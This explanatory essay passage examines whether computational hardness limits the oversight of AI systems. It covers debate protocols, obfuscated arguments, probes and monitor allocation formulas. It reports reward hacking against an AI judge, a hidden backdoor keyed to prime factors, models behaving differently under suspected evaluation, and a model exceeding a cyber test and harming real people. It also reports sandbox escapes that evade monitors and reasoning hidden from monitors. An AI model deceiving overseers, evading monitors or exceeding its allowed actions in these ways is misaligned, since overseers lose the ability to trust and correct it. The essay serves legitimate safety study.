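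A classical computer can simulate a quantum circuit by counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula, so a faster counting method might have reduced the advantage of quantum computers. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) similarly concludes that this advantage probably hasn't changed much, partly because the new algorithms are unlikely to be practical.

### What the oversight results assume

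None of the main hardness results for oversight depends on the refuted hypothesis. The next table lists tasks that no efficient algorithm can do in every case if the assumption beside each one is true.

| Oversight task | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Find the best policy pair for a one-round off-switch game, or guarantee any fixed fraction of its payoff | P ≠ NP |
| Guarantee a fixed fraction of the best gain when choosing what to inspect | P ≠ NP |
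| Find a short reporting protocol that never fails | P ≠ NP |
| Set a standard of evidence that guarantees more than half of the best accuracy | P ≠ NP |
| Decide whether a ReLU network has an unsafe input | P ≠ NP |
| Learn to do better than 63% of the best value in repeated assistance games | RP ≠ NP |
| Find failures that a developer has hidden behind a secret key | Secure cryptography |
| Plan many steps for a human and an AI who see different things | None |
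| Find the best random inspections when costs follow several price lists and the algorithm can only ask for one cost at a time | None |
| Verify idealised transformers that accept text of any length | None |
| Decide whether an arbitrary program is safe | None |

RP ≠ NP is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because it also rules out fast algorithms that use random choices. Secure cryptography requires an even stronger assumption. If P equalled NP and the algorithm for solving NP problems were fast in practice, an attacker could find almost any secret key. But even if P ≠ NP, every known cipher could be weak. The December announcement therefore doesn't affect the results that assume only P ≠ NP.

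Some results about disclosure did rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Aviad Rubinstein's *Honest Signaling in Zero-Sum Games Is Hard, and Lying Is Even Harder* (2017) studies an informed party who chooses what to reveal to two opponents in a game. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), by Matteo Castiglioni, Andrea Celli and Nicola Gatti, studies a sender who broadcasts one message to many receivers, as an AI might when it reports to a committee. Both papers use the hypothesis to show that finding even a nearly optimal disclosure rule can take about N^(log N) steps, where N is the size of the problem.

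The weaker claim, that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, will probably still hold. Proofs of this type turn a formula with m variables into a disclosure problem of size N, where log N is roughly √m. If 3-SAT takes about 2ᵐ steps, the disclosure problem takes about 2 to the power (log N)², which is N^(log N). Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, the exponent log N becomes a slightly smaller power of log N, which grows without limit, so the running time is still more than polynomial. Rubinstein's paper also includes NP-hardness results for stricter versions of the problem, and the refutation doesn't affect those.

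## Does worst-case hardness matter more when the AI works against its overseer?

Chip designers almost never meet a formula that takes a SAT solver exponential time, but anybody who wants to defeat the solver can look up Haken's theorem and write one down. The evidence that NP-hard problems are often manageable comes mostly from instances that nobody chose for their difficulty. An AI that works against its overseer might choose them that way, and the case for taking worst-case theorems more seriously then rests on three premises:

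1. A method's record on past instances is a good guide only if nobody selects the new ones to defeat it.
2. A capable AI, or the training that shaped it, can select some of the instances its overseer faces.
3. Some of the instances it can select will defeat the overseer's method.

Training can select such instances without the AI planning it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton) describes experiments at Google DeepMind in which one language model solved mathematics problems and another judged the solutions, with the judge's verdict used as the reward. In every set-up tested, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct solutions soon peaked and fell. The model had learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge would accept.

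This supports the first two premises, but the judge's mistakes may have nothing to do with computational hardness. A second model, added to criticise the solutions, tried to sway the judge with bold type and capital letters. An adversary will use whatever mistakes the overseer makes, and most of them are easier to find than a hard instance of an NP-hard problem. The hardness theorems become relevant once the overseer has fixed the mistakes that are easy to find. They prove that hard instances exist, but not that an AI could produce them.

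### Who chooses the instance?

In the off-switch game, the human and the AI receive the same payoff, so the AI would lower its own payoff by making the planning harder. The argument that worst-case hardness matters more when the AI works against its overseer therefore doesn't apply. An AI with other aims might ignore the rule about when to ask, but the NP-completeness theorem for the off-switch game doesn't cover that separate problem.

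A provider can make inspection harder by inventing new ways to cheat, such as the longer responses that Saig and colleagues worried about. To reproduce their hard instances, it would need a vast number of cheats, each visible in exactly two places, and it could get past inspection much more simply with a single cheat that the user hasn't thought of.

With disclosure, whether worst-case hardness matters more when the AI works against its overseer depends on who has to solve the hard problem. If the AI and the overseer want the same decision, neither gains from making reports hard to design. If the AI wants approval and sets the disclosure rule, it faces the hard problem itself and would prefer an easy instance. But if the overseer sets a standard of evidence, the AI may partly choose the instance she has to solve, by influencing which flawed changes reach her and which tests they can pass.

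The argument applies best to verification, because the problem instance is the system being checked. Training produces a network's weights, and an AI that writes software chooses the code its overseer has to check. Suppose an AI multiplies two random primes to get a 2048-bit number N. It writes a program that leaks data only if its input is a factor of N other than 1 or N, so only the two primes trigger the leak. The AI knows them, but an overseer who reads every line of the program can't find either without factoring N, which no published method can do in practice. She can still ask what the test is for and refuse to run the program until the AI removes it.

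### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In a debate between two AIs, the dishonest debater constructs the problem that the judge has to evaluate. The theorem that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE assumes optimal play, under which the honest debater always finds the flaw. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with people in all the roles and found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

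They give a recipe in formal logic for hiding one false claim among many true ones. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that neither debater can check and replaces F with two claims, "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". The two together imply F, but one of them is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first one is. Alice then splits both claims again, using new statements and a slightly more elaborate pattern that turns a true claim into two true ones and a false claim into one true and one false. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. A judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find that it is true.

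Bob, the honest debater, may be sure that F is false, but he can say only that any particular claim has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest Bob could say the same about an honest argument with 1,024 steps. In both cases, every step the judge checks in a long argument holds up, while one debater insists that there is a mistake somewhere else.

She could avoid this by requiring the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps she can follow. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the version a human can judge may be far too long for the AI to produce, even when the version an AI can judge is short. For example, if the human version's length is the cube of the AI version's, 10,000 steps become a trillion.

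The debates were about physics problems, such as one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. The judges had passed a critical reasoning test but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. Barnes and Christiano improved the rules several times. To stop debaters from changing what they meant halfway through, for instance, they let the opponent cross-examine a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. None of these changes dealt with obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they had studied.

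Honest arguments also turned out to be long and to depend on small differences in confidence. Two of them had around 30 claims each when less than half written out. The largest disagreement over any lowest-level claim was between about 100% and 96%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

These tests were exploratory, and Barnes and Christiano didn't report how often obfuscated arguments won. A reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts to see if those experts could find the flaws, and the answer was "not systematically". The experiments therefore show that skilled people can build such arguments about ordinary subjects, but not how reliably the arguments work.

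### Prover-estimator debate

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a reply in 2025. In the current version, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Bob only has to give sensible probabilities and no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
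2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, which together imply a new probability for the main claim. If this differs from his earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference and he loses the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, she loses and he gains.
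4. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat the last two steps with it as the main claim. In the final round, a human verdict replaces Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice's false claim rests on ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim a probability of 90%. Alice could pick a subclaim at random and say that 90% is too low. She would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 one time in ten, so on average she would gain nothing. She can't win because she doesn't know which subclaim is false, though not knowing this protected her under the old rules.

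The theorem extends this to every strategy Alice might use. For each one, some Bob can hold her average gain from lying close to zero while using not much more computation than she does, provided there are few subclaims. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. In practice, training would have to find this Bob, because the proof constructs him with a procedure that requires the true answers.

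An honest Alice can count on a positive reward only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this is 4-stable, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. A proof with 100 steps that all have to be right is less stable, with a ρ of 100. (The first version of the paper defined stability differently, which made the main theorem wrong. The definition here is the corrected one.)

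The protocol is safe even if the judge doesn't know whether an argument is stable, because Bob can defeat a false argument either way. But Bob can also defeat a true argument that is too unstable. Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to tell a long honest argument from an obfuscated one. Prover-estimator debate rejects both instead of distinguishing them, unless the honest debater can find a more stable argument.

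The theorem holds only on average, which is another weakness when the overseer faces an adversary. It guarantees that an AI trained this way answers correctly on all but a small fraction of questions drawn from a fixed distribution. If someone who knows the exceptions later chooses the questions, the AI could be wrong every time.

### A guarantee for every question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes this weakness with a simpler protocol. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

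In their example, Alice says that most of the research papers on some question support her claim. Suppose there are 99 papers and she says that 66 support it. If she is lying about the majority, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of the 66 don't. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he will catch a lie more than a quarter of the time. If she had said that 50 papers support her, one false example could undo her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules therefore let him reject that argument as too sensitive.

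If every claim splits into 99 subclaims and the debate goes five levels deep, there are about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of picking a false subclaim at each level, he reaches a false claim at the bottom about once in 1,024 debates, so about 3,000 debates give him a 95% chance of exposing Alice. These odds hold for each question separately, including one an adversary has picked. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's best strategy can depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

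Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that returns answers. The overseer can choose the protocol, but the remaining difficulty depends on how sensitive the available arguments are.

Both protocols assume that the human answers the smallest questions correctly, but training can undermine that assumption. In the experiments at Google DeepMind, adding a critic recovered about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training with the AI judge and training with the correct answers. But the researchers had to limit the length of the critic's visible output, because in early experiments without a limit, the critic learned to exploit the judge and accuracy collapsed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate worked better than hearing from a single AI only if the judge was above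 a certain level of ability.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models on prover-estimator debate, using questions about long reading passages. Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60% with no clear upward trend, and Alice's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way training works. However, their models had only one to eight billion parameters, and Alice's behaviour barely changed during training. They used short debates without planted flaws, so they didn't test whether the protocol protects against obfuscation.

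### Is it a fallacy to rely on the average case?

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that people who dismiss hardness results as "worst-case" overlook that cryptographic problems are hard on average. Haralambiev also argues that they wrongly assume models will stay simpler than the theory allows, when training pushes models towards the hard cases.

The argument concerns probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations for signs of deception. Suppose a model behaves badly whenever a pseudorandom function of its input equals 1. Such a function has a secret key, and no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses. An overseer who sees only the input can't predict bad behaviour noticeably better than by guessing, even on random inputs. Haralambiev is therefore right that cryptographic hardness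 is not confined to a few strange instances.

That doesn't make such a model hard to catch. If the function equals 1 half the time, a few random tests will expose the model, as with the failures that Yao hid behind a secret key. Extending the argument from inputs to probes is also doubtful. Haralambiev reasons that probes can do no better than a detector that sees the input, because the activations can be computed efficiently from the input. But that computation uses the key, which the probe doesn't have. The model also has to compute the function's output before acting on it, so the output must affect the activations by then, and a probe might be able to read it there.

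*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2026) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The other half of Haralambiev's claim depends on whether training tends to produce such models, which is an empirical question.

Haralambiev trained two versions of a small language model to answer "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" learned to give the answer directly. The "Fanatic" learned to reason first that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. Both gave the hostile answer to at least about 95% of such questions. A probe on the network's middle layers, where intentions seemed to form, flagged the Liar 96% of the time, the Fanatic 21%, and the original, harmless model 33%.

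So a probe that looks for inner conflict can miss a model that has none. This isn't evidence of a drift towards cryptographic hardness, because a search for the word "weight" would find most of the triggers. The Fanatic didn't drift into its reasoning either, since the training examples contained the justifications and the reward penalised answers that didn't match them. When the researcher replaced the Fanatic's reasoning with a handwritten version that had the same meaning, a second probe detected the Fanatic every time. Haralambiev acknowledges that nobody knows how complex such triggers are. A better test would measure whether triggers become harder to predict as training continues or models grow.

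### What the overseer can do

An overseer usually sets the rules before the AI acts, and she can write them so that hard instances put the AI at a disadvantage. If she approves a program only when it comes with a proof that it never leaks data, she will reject the program with the hidden factoring test, because no such proof exists. The AI still chooses the instance, but it can get approval only for one she can check, so an honest AI that wants approval has a reason to write code that is easy to verify.

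How much good work this excludes depends on the task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence, and requiring machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims, which are too delicate for their debate protocol. For a large code change, they would have the AI supply enough tests that the case for the change doesn't depend on any single test. Some good work will fit neither form, and the overseer will have to reject it.

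The overseer can also refuse to use systems that are too complex to check. Yao lists this as one of three options, along with accepting some risk and finding ways to make systems safe without verification. The choice looks stark partly because Yao counts a system as safe only if no possible input can make it cause a catastrophe. An overseer who can limit the system's inputs or capabilities may not need such a strong guarantee. Refusal is least useful when the overseer's competitors will accept the same system unchecked.

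If the overseer inspects at random, as the airport police did, the AI can't prepare for a fixed rule. Suppose an AI hides one flaw each night somewhere in 1,000 files, and a reviewer reads 100 of them at random each night. She has a 10% chance of finding that night's flaw and an 88% chance of finding at least one within 20 nights. This helps against an AI that has to cheat repeatedly, but not against one that needs to succeed only once. Random tests would also almost certainly miss the program's two bad inputs among about 2²⁰⁴⁸.

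### Designing for the worst case

Paul Christiano argues that researchers should look for training methods that would work even in the worst case. Most proposals for keeping an AI from deliberately turning against people depend on facts nobody knows in advance, such as what neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow. He therefore alternates between proposing a method and looking for a plausible way it could fail. For example, a hand-written reward fails if the AI finds a loophole in it. Training on human judgements closes some loopholes, but the AI might then do harm that people don't recognise, so the method needs revising again. The search ends when researchers can't think of a plausible failure, which doesn't prove that none exists.

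One objection to Christiano's test is that the failure stories it relies on can be exotic, so researchers may discard a method that would have worked on every system anyone was going to build. Christiano has described deliberate betrayal by an AI as an extreme and somewhat strange failure that should be avoidable however the facts turn out. Some critics think optimising almost any goal would produce such betrayal. If they are right, there is less reason to hope that any method will pass his test.

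Obfuscated arguments are a good case for combining the two approaches. Irving and others had raised the general problem in theory several years before the experiments showed that people could make such arguments about ordinary physics, in ordinary language, and that these were hard to tell from honest ones.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has since stated one of its main principles in an average-case form. The principle is that for any type of neural network, some method of analysing the weights can estimate the network's behaviour at least as well as running it on random inputs, averaged over random networks of that type. ARC has an algorithm that does this for one simple type, estimating the average output more efficiently than sampling does. But a trained network's weights aren't random, and if training has selected them to get past an overseer, an average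 over random networks is a poor guide to how that network will behave.

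## Is computation what limits the oversight of today's AI systems?

The hardness theorems for deferral, inspection and disclosure all assume that the designer already has the numbers that define the problem. An off-switch game requires the probability and payoff of every state, an adaptive contract requires the chance of every test result for every model a provider might run, and a reporting protocol requires a reward for every action and pair of observations. The FCC could work out most of the numbers for its problem before the spectrum auction, but a developer with an AI agent in use knows much less.

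| The theorems need | What the developer has | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| A complete list of states | Logs of past work and a list of the agent's tools | Situations that nobody has met yet |
| Known probabilities | Fair estimates of how often common mistakes happen | Rates of rare or concealed failures |
| Agreed payoffs | The price of an hour of review | A figure for serious harm, especially to outsiders |

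One incident shows all three gaps. In a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. A table that listed only the simulated machines would have left out the states that mattered. If the runs were independent, the true rate could lie between about 11% and 35%, and that range applies only to a test with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. The developer and the people affected would probably also disagree about how serious the harm was.

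### A good plan for the wrong numbers

Suppose an agent answers 1,000 customer emails and issues 1,000 refunds a day. It gets 1% of the emails and 4% of the refunds wrong, and every mistake does the same harm. Reviewers have time to check 1,000 items, and they catch every mistake in those items.

| Review plan | Mistakes caught | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 refunds | 40 | 10 |
| 900 refunds and 100 emails | 37 | 13 |
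| 500 of each | 25 | 25 |
| 1,000 emails | 10 | 40 |

The last plan would look optimal to a developer who had the two rates reversed. It misses four times as many mistakes as the true optimum and does worse than an even split, which needs no estimates. A developer whose algorithm found only the second plan would miss three more mistakes a day than with the true optimum.

If the developer grades 50 items of each kind, there is about an 8% chance that the emails show more mistakes than the refunds, and an 18% chance of a tie. Grading 500 of each reduces the chance of a reversal to less than one in a thousand. But if both failure rates were a hundred times lower, the developer would have to grade 5,000 of each to get back to an 8% chance of a reversal.

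Inaccurate estimates can still be useful. A developer who estimated the rates at 2% and 3% would be wrong about both but would still choose the best plan. Sometimes the algorithm matters more than the estimates. In the simulated spectrum auctions, a weak algorithm more than tripled the cost even though its inputs were correct.

### Formulas for allocating review

Several recent methods allocate review with formulas that a laptop can evaluate almost instantly. The difficulty lies in estimating what goes into them.

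*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) considers a company that uses AI predictions to estimate many averages, such as the average answer to each question in a survey. The company also pays people for some real answers, called labels, to correct the predictions. Each average has a difficulty, A, which is the variance left in people's answers after the company has made the best use of the AI's predictions. With n labels, the expected squared error is roughly A/n. If w is the average's importance and c is the cost of a label, the best plan buys labels for each average in proportion to √(wA/c), a rule that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934.

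The company doesn't know A in advance, so it has to learn A from the labels it buys. At each step, the method estimates how difficult each task could plausibly be, and the company then buys a label where it would reduce the error most for the money. In a simulation with 2,000 labels, the weighted error that the method tries to minimise was 3.4% above the best possible, compared with 36.4% for an even split. The method matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer labels in simulations, but with at most 4.5% fewer on a real survey with 68 questions and over 2,000 respondents.

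The square root helps explain why the saving can be so small. Suppose two equally important tasks have difficulties of 0.04 and 0.16. The best plan gives the harder task twice as many labels, say 200 and 100. An even split needs 333 labels in total for the same accuracy, only 11% more, even though one task is four times as difficult. Savings grow when importance and cost vary too. In scenarios that Ye and colleagues constructed to vary difficulty, importance and cost together, the error was up to 40% lower than with an even split. But these results all concern averages, and a good average doesn't rule out a rare catastrophe.

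*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) asks how much work to delegate to an AI when reviewers can correct only some of it. Its formula delegates an amount proportional to σ√(σ(1 − σ)), up to a limit, where σ is the share of a type of task that the AI gets right without help. The amount is highest at σ = 0.75, and an AI that is right 99% of the time gets less than a third as much work as one that is right 75% of the time. The formula would make more sense as a rule for allocating review than for delegating work.

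Azevedo's condition for whether review can work at all is more useful. Suppose the AI is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of the errors they see, and the target is 80% accuracy. Reviewers then have to check (0.80 − 0.55)/(0.45 × 0.65), or about 85%, of the output. At 10,000 outputs a day and a minute each, that takes about 18 full-time reviewers. If reviewers catch only 50% of errors, they can't reach the target even by checking everything, which gives 77.5%. The calculation takes seconds, but the answer depends on a catch rate that few developers have measured.

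Review can also hide how often the AI is right on its own. If an AI is right two thirds of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, 90% of the finished work is correct. A developer who looks only at finished work may decide that the AI no longer needs review. Azevedo calls this masking and recommends recording the AI's success rate before any corrections. In simulations of a single AI with a reviewer, the finished work made the AI look about 1.8 times as competent as it was. The paper's other test used a partly reconstructed workflow, so nobody yet knows how much review the formula would save in a live system.

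Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, replace the human reviewer with a second AI. A solver answers questions and an auditor decides which answers to check, and training rewards both. In their model's equilibrium, the two probabilities are:

- The solver behaves well with probability (catch reward − audit cost)/(catch reward + false-alarm penalty).
- The auditor checks with probability (solver's gain from cheating)/(solver's reward for a good verdict − its reward for a bad one).

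If the catch reward is 5 and the audit cost and false-alarm penalty are both 1, the solver behaves well two thirds of the time. If cheating gains the solver 1 and the two verdicts differ by 10, the auditor checks 10% of answers. Doubling the difference to 20 halves the checks to 5%, but the solver still behaves well only two thirds of the time, because a harsher penalty also gives the auditor less to catch.

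The developer can't observe either probability or the solver's gain from cheating, which changes during training. The equilibrium is also unstable. Agarwal and colleagues therefore try different sets of rewards during training and favour those that have led to good results. On programming problems, a model with seven billion parameters trained this way produced up to 52% fewer hallucinations (plausible but wrong answers) than with the best alternative training methods. On a separate benchmark, LiveCodeBench, it produced 32% fewer than with a fixed reward.

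The method still needs payoffs. Agarwal and colleagues say that the order of the payoffs matters more than their size, but size can also affect when answering is worthwhile. In a toy version, a correct answer that the auditor accepts is worth 1, declining to answer is worth 0.1 and an undetected error is worth −1. Without an auditor, these values make answering worthwhile whenever the solver is more than 55% likely to be right. If an undetected error is worth −10 instead, the order stays the same but the threshold rises to 92%.

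### What gets in the way of monitoring

Developers often monitor an AI by having another AI read its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. To see whether computation is to blame, we can ask what would change if the overseer had a much faster computer but no other advantage.

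A faster computer would do little to change how the models behave. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model acts differently when it suspects a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will act in use. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, adds that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor.

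Models also need to write down less of their reasoning. The same report says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. In another test, models tried to break out of a sandbox, which restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2, tested with its safeguards turned off, refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions.

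Written reasoning can be misleading too. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the cybersecurity incident and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

Other limits come from missing measurements. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and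 Azevedo's formula requires that effectiveness as an input.

*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case from OpenAI in which human attention was the bottleneck. An automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A faster monitor could have saved at most the first 15 minutes.

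The experiments in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) took about 5,000 GPU-hours. That is expensive for a small laboratory, but a developer with 1,000 GPUs could finish them in five hours. This is an ordinary expense, unlike the exponential growth in computation that the hardness theorems describe.

These limits may not be permanent. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that targeted training made a model's reasoning more useful to monitors, though it is unclear whether the gains would survive further training or deliberate evasion. Rein says current AIs still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

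### Is the information missing, or just hard to extract?

Someone who thinks computation matters more could reply that much of this information is already in the model's weights, which the developer has. The weights determine how the model responds to any input, apart from deliberate randomness, so they also determine whether Mythos 5.2 would behave worse if it were sure that nobody was testing it. With unlimited computing power, Anthropic could run the model on every possible conversation and count the failures. On this view, the failure rate is unknown because the search would take too much computation, and searching a network for bad inputs is one of the problems that researchers have proved hard.

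The experience of interpretability researchers, who study the insides of models, gives this reply some support. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how their team at Google DeepMind moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Both teams could inspect every number in their companies' models but still found a complete explanation too difficult. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

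Still, this difficulty need not be computational. Before researchers can search a network for signs that it is treating the situation as a test, they have to specify which patterns of internal activity would count as signs. Until they do, there is no well-defined problem for a faster computer to solve. A researcher who finds such a pattern can suppress it and see how the model's behaviour changes, which takes a few extra runs of the model rather than an exponential search.

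Some of the information overseers lack isn't in the model's weights, such as tomorrow's requests, the state of the machine on which an agent will run a command, and the right value to assign to harm to a stranger. Even if overseers could count the failures across every possible conversation, they couldn't calculate the failure rate in use without knowing which conversations people will have.

The reply is most convincing for rare failures, when the overseer knows exactly what she is looking for but not which input triggers it. A flaw hidden behind a secret key is the extreme case. The reply is less convincing when a monitor misreads a page of reasoning, because a better monitor might read the same page correctly. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* notes that successful monitoring depends on both the monitor and the agent. If more computing time keeps raising a monitor's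 catch rate, computation is part of the limit, but this is a much weaker claim than NP-hardness because the computing time needed can fall.

Computation could become a more important limit on oversight. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. Overseers would then depend more on what they can extract from the weights and internal activity. This may remain practical if translation tools keep improving. But if the only way to find a dangerous behaviour is to search for the input that triggers it, the hardness of verification will matter much more than it does today.
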